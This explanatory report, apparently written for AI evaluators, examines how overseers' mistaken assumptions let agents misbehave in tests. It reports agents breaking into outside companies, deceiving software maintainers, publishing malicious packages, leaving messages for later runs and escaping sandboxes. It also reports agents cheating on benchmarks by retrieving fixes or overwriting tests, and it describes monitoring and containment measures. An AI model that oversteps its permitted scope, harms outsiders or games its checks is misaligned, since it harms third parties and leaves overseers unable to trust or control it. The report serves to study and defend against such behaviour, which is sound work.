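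More feedback allows more optimisation, but at a poor rate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing and risks making the answers worse. Doubling the useful K therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to a million.

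In both experiments, the model that supplied the comparisons was right by definition, so the only errors came from imitating it imperfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can also be mistaken, as when the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, but they leave this source of error out of their study.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the limiting case of an agent that knows its environment fully and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They count its performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that an agent with no knowledge could still meet. To prevent this, the designer has to convey at least D/p bits about what they want. D is larger when maximising an arbitrary reward gives worse results relative to the threshold. For each detailed outcome, the agent has a best chance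 of bringing it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. Since most detailed outcomes are rarely attainable, p is tiny and the bound is enormous.

One example is an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would not have got a change accepted.

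The bound depends on strong assumptions. In the basic version, knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, whereas people and trained models routinely generalise. An extended version groups similar outcomes together but still allows no learning from one group to the next. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward, so it does not apply when an overseer keeps correcting the reward. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable limit on optimisation, an agent can do better than an uninformed one even when the designer conveys very little. An overseer with uncertain beliefs can therefore restrict how hard the agent searches, though this makes the agent less useful.

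### Results on current agents

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs in which recent agents had passed a task, looking for passes obtained by deliberately exploiting the test or misrepresenting the work. On SWEBench Pro, a set of programming tasks, they compared models from the same company on tasks that all the models had passed, and counted a task if any passing run contained such a violation.

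| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | 104 |

The newer models committed violations on many tasks where the older ones did not. Only Fable 5 committed a violation on 25 tasks, and only Opus 4.7 did on one. For the OpenAI pair, the figures were 70 and one. The main route was getting the solution from the project's version history. Until the newer models arrived, a test designer who had left that history in place and checked that older models made little use of it would have had reasonable grounds for thinking it did little harm.

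The trend reversed in the next generation, when the share fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of Anthropic's drop comes from the method, because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and failed tasks are excluded from the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the share still fell from 67% to 11%.

Neither the rise nor the fall can be attributed to the models alone. Luo and colleagues kept each test as its operators had run it, and the runs differed in whether the agent could access the version history or the internet. They therefore do not credit the fall to better alignment.

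Other measurements also do not show cheating rising steadily with ability. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on visible and held-out tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models also completed 86% and 88% of the tasks, so a lack of skill does not explain why they had no exploits.

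An agent that can solve a task honestly has less to gain from a shortcut. The invented case leaves this out because its exploit is always better than the honest solution. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less reward hacking among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models on a fixed set of problems, but could not rule out that the behaviour had shifted to harder ones. If so, an overseer should expect reward hacking on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, and should not be reassured by good behaviour on easy ones.

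### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The incident that AISI disclosed in August 2026 involved a hard task. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent has to solve a security problem, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

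The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters the developers normally use to block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what the agents could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then searched all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, dating from July 25 to 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

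In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

Nine runs out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. That agent also left messages, accounts and files in public places, which later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

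AISI correctly listed what the agents could reach but misjudged what they would do with that access. Three of its choices relied on how earlier agents had behaved. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. It had not told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It also had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran, and the alert came from general network security.

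The faulty prompts mentioned earlier also contributed. They wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the prompts cannot fully explain its behaviour.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was less forgiving, calling attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters. His criticism is fair for July 2026, because OpenAI had reported its own agents' break-in a week earlier. Whether it is fair for previous years depends on what earlier agents did under similar conditions. AISI, which describes those conditions as common practice in the field, is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. If it finds any, the old risk judgment was wrong from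 the start, not just out of date.

AISI announced several changes:

- It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, as its other tests already had. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, where before it was the default.
- A monitor will follow each test while it runs and be able to flag or block actions outside the permitted scope.
- Test designers will assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and will limit in advance how far it could get.
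- Additional checks will confirm that the instructions are correct and that an agent can solve the task in the intended way.

The institute also planned an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

### Capability and disposition

The selection argument treats an agent as a search process that takes whatever scores best, but real models differ in what they will do. Anthropic measured this after its own incidents by building simulated tests and running eight of its models through them. In one test, the agent had to break into a target to find a hidden piece of text, but a configuration error put the only solution outside the permitted scope. This test covered conduct from both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, such as attacking outsiders and deceiving code reviewers. Another test used ordinary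 programming tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
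| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table, but it took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5, so the rate of these actions does not depend on capability alone.

In a third test, Anthropic built a simplified copy of the events in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, with exploits made easy so that willingness mattered more than skill. None of the eight models, including the standard Opus 4.8, carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking during training is also the main reason its models differ in their attempts to leave the sandbox, but it has not confirmed this. If it is right, an overseer who is mistaken about a training environment can end up rewarding cheating there, which makes the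 resulting agent more willing to exploit the next mistake.

Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply outside the tests. Another AI system ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake, which partly excuses the behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and acted on it less often when they did. They might behave better still in a setting they believed was real, or they might wrongly conclude that it was fake, as Mythos 5 did on the live internet. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is better evidence than the exact percentages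 or the order of models with similar rates.

A capable agent can also notice an overseer's error and report it. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 was working on a hacking exercise and accidentally cut off its target by giving it another machine's network address. The agent recognised that it could no longer solve the task and used a command meant to end the run, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the test software incorrectly. The agent tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it looked for other ways to reach the target, found the open internet connection and broke into somebody else's machine.

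The agent had given the overseer accurate information eight times, but no one could receive it. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than its other three, largely because of those attempts. The attempts do not excuse the break-in, since the agent hardly considered whether the machine had anything to do with the exercise. But a working stop command would probably have prevented the break-in, and it would also have alerted Anthropic to the fault in the exercise.

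An agent that notices an error may not act on it. Anthropic's internal research model once recognised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment, the same model backed off in only about 5% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 in about 14%. Overseers should make it easy for agents to report mistakes, but should not rely on them to do so.

### What to recheck when something changes

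An overseer cannot retest every belief before every run, but can check what each one is based on. Some beliefs are based on a barrier that works against any agent, such as a machine having no network connection. Others are based only on experience, such as the belief that agents use the internet just to download tools. These are no longer reliable once the agent or its powers change. Beliefs based on software controls fall in between, because the controls work only until an agent finds a flaw in them, as OpenAI's agents did.

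Before a run with anything new, overseers should therefore write down why they expect each important assumption to hold. If the only reason is that no agent has broken the assumption so far, they should treat it as unknown until someone has tested it in the new setup or added a barrier that makes it unnecessary.

| What is new | Assumptions to recheck first |
|---|---|
| Model | Agents will not use an opening they have ignored before; known flaws in the scorer are too hard to exploit; the agent will stay within limits that nobody has stated |
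| Tool | The list of what the agent can reach, including what the new tool makes possible in combination with the old ones; the logs record what the tool does |
| Permission | Who and what the agent's actions can affect; whether somebody can undo them; whether the instructions say what the permission is not for |
| Larger reasoning budget, longer run or more attempts | Rare flaws will stay rare; the agent will still follow instructions from early in the run; an agent that gets stuck can stop and report it |

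A new model needs these checks even if its developer reports better behaviour, because an average across tests is weak evidence about any one opening. The models in Anthropic's table don't improve consistently from one release to the next, and their ranking differs between the two tests.

In the invented case, a clean record may be weak evidence that the environment is sound for an agent with a larger budget. If 1 plan in 1,000 exploits a blind spot, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 plans will do so. An overseer could then reasonably believe that the environment is sound, but the next agent, with 10,000 plans, would almost certainly exploit the blind spot. Past experience is better measured by the number and variety of attempts it covers, compared with those the new agent will make, than by months without an incident.

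Agents also follow instructions less reliably as runs get longer. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When three turns of the model's own work followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%. An overseer who states a rule once at the start of a ten-hour run therefore needs to repeat it or enforce it with a network control.

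An overseer who doesn't have time to recheck everything should start with the assumptions that could cause the most damage if wrong. The overseer should check whether the agent can reach people or systems outside the test before checking whether the scorer is accurate, because a score can be corrected after the run.

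## Listing what the agent can reach, and testing the list

To find out whether an agent can reach people or systems outside a test, an overseer has to list every possible route out and try each one from inside the environment. In 2026, an internet connection that nobody knew was open let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google break into real companies' systems during tests.

### The inventory

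A route is any way the agent can read information, change something, spend money, communicate or obtain credentials such as passwords and access keys. The internet connection is the obvious route, but agents can also pass messages through a shared folder, or use a password left in a settings file to get into a system the overseer never considered part of the environment.

One open route can lead an agent to others. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 read live websites, looked for money to pay for a phone number, registered an email address and published a malicious software package. The model then used credentials leaked from a computer that had installed the package. An overseer who finds an open route should ask what else the agent could reach through it.

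For each route, the inventory records whether it is open, who believes this and on what evidence. Part of an inventory for a hacking test, in which the agent should attack only a simulated network, might look like this:

| Route | Belief, and who holds it | Evidence so far | Test from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from the internet | Closed (test builder) | Network settings | Try to reach several outside addresses from every machine in the exercise |
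| Changing files on the package server | Closed; downloads only (network engineer) | Design document | Try to upload a file, and to reach another site through the server |
| Spending money | Closed (developer) | Nobody gave the agent an account | Search the machines for payment details and cloud accounts |
| Communicating with other runs | Closed (test builder) | None | Leave a file during one run and look for it during another |
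| Obtaining credentials | Fictional ones only (test builder) | None | Search for passwords and keys, and ask their owners whether any are real |

The best evidence of what an agent can reach is a recent test on the machines it will use. Network settings are weaker evidence, because they show what somebody told the software to do, which may differ from what it does. A sentence in the prompt is not evidence, because its author is only passing on a belief.

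The inventory also has to name the systems in scope. It should include their network addresses, because a fictional company can share its name with a real one. Test builders can avoid some of these clashes by using web addresses that end in .test or .example. Internet standards reserve these endings, so nobody can register a live website under them. But an agent may recognise such an address as artificial.

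### Testing from inside

The tests have to cover every machine the agent might control, including those it is supposed to break into. The misconfiguration in Anthropic's incidents affected machines that the models accessed during the exercise, so a test run only from the agent's starting point might have missed it.

A failed connection attempt is good evidence that a connection is closed only if the same attempt would succeed over an open one. The overseer can check this by running the test on a computer known to be online. The test should try outside addresses by number as well as by name, since a fault in name lookup can make an open connection appear closed. Any later change to the setup makes the result out of date.

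Watching a few trial runs is a poor substitute for testing directly what the agent can reach. Irregular, the security company that built the tests in Anthropic's incidents, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, 100 trial runs would have had at most a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would have required about 30,000 runs. A direct test would probably have found the connection at once, because it was open whether or not an agent used it.

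### Anthropic's four incidents

In each of the four tests, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, an exercise called capture the flag. All four prompts said the model had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames this on a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about.

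Those explanations describe different faults, and the public accounts do not fully settle which occurred. A written inventory that both companies had to approve would have revealed a disagreement about how the test should work, but if they agreed and the machines were set up wrongly, only a connection test would have revealed the error. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the AI developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that tests of this kind typically have internet access. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Neither Anthropic's July report nor Irregular's account mentions a connection test before the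 runs.

Two gaps in the task definition made the open connection more dangerous. In one test, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but it missed this one because the site was little known. The instructions gave the model its target's internal addresses, but none of the four prompts said which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead.

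Opus 4.7 carried out its attacks in four runs, and the other three incidents involved one run each, for a total of seven. The Opus 4.7 attacks did the most serious damage that Anthropic reported in July. The model obtained credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5's malicious package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company unrelated to the exercise. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to end the run, then broke into an outside machine.

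Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, yet nobody intervened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic began to look for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. It started reviewing transcripts on July 23 and found signs of internet access the same day, so the fault was easy to find once somebody looked.

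According to Anthropic, checking every path to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. Both companies could also have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic also considers it likely that the models would have stayed off the internet if the prompts had clearly stated the scope. A test by the UK AI Security Institute provides some evidence against this. As OpenAI (2026) describes it, the prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, and some agents still acted against outsiders. However, the prompt did not specify how agents were allowed to use their internet connection, and the agents knew they had one. Stating the scope is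 worthwhile, but it cannot replace closing the connection.

### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular's tests also led to break-ins by other developers' models. OpenAI learned of its case on July 29. Its models had received the same false statement that they were offline, and one attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name.

Meta confirmed on August 5 that a model had broken into another company's systems during a test. In a statement to CNN, a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and the test was a capture-the-flag exercise. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. The Information reported,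 based on unnamed sources, that the model also changed the other company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*.

Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Sabin writes that the fictional target again had a real company's name, and that the model got in by guessing passwords or using credentials it had found in public. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real and reportedly took no information.

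| Developer | What the overseers assumed | Part played by a shared name | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model was offline, as the prompt stated | In one of four incidents | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records, malicious code on 15 systems |
| OpenAI | The model was offline, as the prompt stated | Yes | Break-in at one website and use of credentials found there |
| Meta | The model was offline | Not disclosed | Break-in at one company; changes to its systems, according to unnamed sources |
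| Google | The model was offline | Yes | Break-ins at three companies; reportedly no information taken |

All four developers made the same mistake about their agents' internet connection. Listing what the agents could reach and testing that list would have corrected it, but would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, which knew its agents were online.

The four developers' cases are not independent evidence of how often such faults occur. Irregular attributes them to one underlying issue, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the story is mainly about managing a supplier. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward disputes Irregular's count, objecting that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. Irregular traces the issue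 to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the fault affected more than one test, and withdrawing the test with the unlucky name would not have been enough.

### Hazard analysis with STAMP and STPA

Safety engineers have long studied accidents that begin with a false belief about a system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or software, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process and how it will respond. If the process model is wrong, an accident can happen even though no part has broken.

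NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example. Most likely, the jolt of its legs unfolding during the descent triggered the sensors that detect a landing, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors and software worked as designed, but the software's process model wrongly represented the craft as being on the ground.

An overseer is a controller in this sense, and an environment model is a process model. Leveson's method for anticipating such accidents is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and John Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps, which apply to the assumption "the sandbox has no internet access" as follows.

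**Defining losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is damage to the data or computers of people outside the test. A hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss. The hazard here is that an agent instructed to attack can exchange traffic with outside systems. The analysts therefore require that the sandbox block such traffic and that somebody notice and stop the run if any gets through.

**A control structure diagram** shows who controls what and what feedback they receive. Anthropic supplied the model and wrote the prompt, Irregular built the environment, and the network settings limited the agent. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The diagram would therefore show that there was very little feedback to correct a mistaken belief about the network.

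**Identify unsafe control actions.** STPA asks how each action, or its absence, could lead to the hazard.

| How control can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | The agent contacts an outside system and nobody stops the run |
| Somebody takes an action that creates the hazard | The operator starts the run while the connection is open |
| The timing or order is wrong | The operator tests the connection, then changes the network settings |
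| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The block on outside traffic lapses when software rebuilds a machine during the run |

An operator may start a run while a connection that should be closed is still open, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the operator has no information about the connection, or tested a different machine, a test from inside the agent's environment, on the same machines, would show that it is open. If the developer and its partner each think the other has closed it, making one named person responsible would resolve the confusion. If the operator ordered the block but the software failed to apply it, a launch program that starts the run only after a successful test would catch the failure.

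The agent is also a controller, and the prompt shapes its process model. Anthropic's false statement about internet access reflected its own mistake, but because it was in the prompt, it also misled the models and gave them a reason to think real systems were part of the exercise.

STPA shows which checks are missing, but it cannot determine whether a connection is open. It depends on analysts thinking of the right scenarios, and it gives no probabilities. Its third step works best when a controller has few possible actions, but an agent that can run commands has an enormous number. Analysts can reduce this difficulty by examining the routes available to the agent instead of trying to predict each command.

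Researchers have begun to apply the method to advanced AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in an agent's work, then turning the results into enforceable rules about where data may go and the order in which the agent may use its tools. Neither paper measures whether developers who use the method have fewer incidents.

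### What Anthropic now requires of partners

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. On August 31, it announced that it had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself. Several of them concern what the agent can reach:

- Hacking tests run in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.
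- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model under test examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Every prompt states which targets, actions and parts of the network are in and out of scope.

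Partners also have to confirm that the task is solvable and to monitor the run live. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves the permitted scope.

The guidance says to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If the connection turns out to be open, such a claim would mislead the agent, but the instruction would still make sense. An instruction only works if the agent follows it, so the partner still has to verify the isolation.

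The escape test can find routes that nobody put on the list, but it relies on the model to make a real effort and report what it finds. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and at that rate 1,000 similar attempts would include about 30 escapes. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length before evaluations that involve hundreds or thousands of runs. Ordinary runs could produce far fewer escapes, because the agent may never try to escape.

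### Realism, permitted connections and outside checks

Irregular argues that hacking tests sometimes need internet access because real attackers use the internet, so an isolated test may underestimate what a model could help them do. This justifies access in some tests but does not excuse these incidents, in which the developers had meant the models to be offline. Realism also makes a leak more dangerous. Anthropic points out that simulated networks commonly contain realistic details, so a model cannot tell that a target is real from its appearance alone.

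Test builders can often put copies of the necessary websites and software inside the sandbox. This takes work, and the copies may lack something that an attacker would use. If the test requires the live internet, the people who approve it should write down why the agent needs access and which outside systems it may contact. If nobody can monitor and stop the run, isolation is the better choice, even though a low score is then weaker evidence of what the model could do online.

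Network controls can block everything except a list of permitted connections, or permit everything except a list of forbidden ones. A list of permitted connections is safer when the inventory is incomplete. If it omits a server that the agent needs, the task fails and somebody investigates, whereas a server missing from a list of forbidden connections stays open and nothing draws attention to the error. Nobody could list every outside company that an agent might attack, so hacking tests should use a list of permitted connections. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

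A permitted connection can carry more than its purpose requires. For example, some agents used OpenAI's package server as a message board. The inventory therefore has to record what can pass through each permitted connection, and the tests have to include attempts to misuse those connections.

Developers also have to choose who does the checking. Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone, and an independent assessment of its models. But with a partner, knowledge of the environment is split between two organisations. Irregular runs thousands of simulations or more before a typical release, usually within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to discover that the two sides have different assumptions. And when several developers depend on the same partner, one fault can affect all of them.

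A developer that relies on its partner's assurances also has little evidence if something goes wrong. Woodward criticised Irregular's account for omitting dates, who was responsible for the repairs and any criteria for verifying the repairs. Irregular says it will document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers, recheck fictional names before each run and create a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Outsiders cannot yet judge how well these measures work.

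In-house checks can also miss errors, because people who build an environment can easily repeat their own assumptions when they test it. When Anthropic searched its internal evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic has also given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents, but that investigation comes too late to protect the organisations the models attacked.

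The builder and the developer should therefore each test the connections before the run, using their own scripts, and compare the results with the same written inventory. Repeating a connection test takes little effort compared with running thousands of simulations. For tests in which an agent could do serious harm, an outside specialist should also look for routes that both missed. If any result contradicts the inventory, the run should not start until somebody finds out why.

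## Checking that the task and its scorer measure what they seem to

Even in a perfectly sealed sandbox, a score can mislead the overseer about the agent. People usually take a pass as a sign that the agent has some ability and a failure as a sign that it doesn't. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) identify two conditions that this inference depends on. A test has task validity if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the designer wants to test. It has outcome validity if the scorer passes an attempt if and only if the attempt solves the task. If either condition fails, the agent can seem more or less capable than it is.

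| Fault | What happens | What the overseer wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The task has a shortcut | The agent passes by looking up the answer | The agent has the ability |
| The task is impossible | The agent fails, however able it is | The agent lacks the ability |
| The scorer is too lenient | A wrong solution passes | The agent solved the task |
| The scorer is too strict | A correct solution fails | The agent could not solve the task |

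### Audits of agent benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare models. Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist based on their own experience, earlier reports of faults and a study of 17 widely used agent benchmarks. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found faults in the tasks of seven, the scorers of seven and the reporting of results for all ten.

In one of the ten, τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. For these tasks, the scorer only checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of them, and they make up 38% of the airline set. A GPT-4o agent that tried to help the customers scored 35% on the whole set.

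Experiments on other benchmarks measured errors in both directions.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the input, but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The scorer looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | About 33 points too high |
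| OSWorld (the tasks that use the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could score by cheating, and Zhu and colleagues do not report that any agent did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, used an AI tool to search its past transcripts for actual cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which CAISI published in December 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, agents succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, they succeeded by consulting newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of the logs and by disabling checks in the tests in at least 0.2%. The highest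 rate was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

Version history, the main shortcut in the SWEBench Pro runs described earlier, was already a problem in 2025, when users found that some SWE-bench environments still contained the later fixes. The maintainers had believed their code removed this history. They said they had missed the fault partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it. Other benchmarks needed separate repairs. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and a smaller one in SWE-bench Multilingual.

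Later measurements found far more cheating than CAISI had. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro. Its score fell sharply when the testers sealed the version history and restricted internet access. The two audits are not directly comparable because CAISI gave minimum rates for runs of older models, while Jain counted only the successes of one newer model.

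A scorer that is too strict makes an agent look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

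If 82 tasks are close to impossible, an agent that relies on the description alone will struggle to score above about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes. The model had seen material from the benchmark in training, and running it in a sandbox does not remove that knowledge.

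OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, which lowers scores, and others were too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which raises them. Only the flagged tasks were reviewed closely, so the count omits any broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

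### ExploitGym's unsolved tasks

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a real program into a working attack. As in other capture-the-flag tests, the agent has to submit a hidden flag, which it should be able to reach only by running code without permission. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as successful only if an AI judge also finds that the agent used the flaw it was given.

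The second check makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the given flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, with 157 through the given flaw. In most of the other cases, the agent had found a more powerful flaw nearby. Checking only the flag is still a useful measure of whether the agent can break in by any route, but it overstates how often the agent can exploit a particular flaw, which a security team needs to know when deciding how urgently to repair it.

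Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, because some flaws can crash a program but give an attacker no further control. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports an estimate from the benchmark's designers that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard setup. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. These tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

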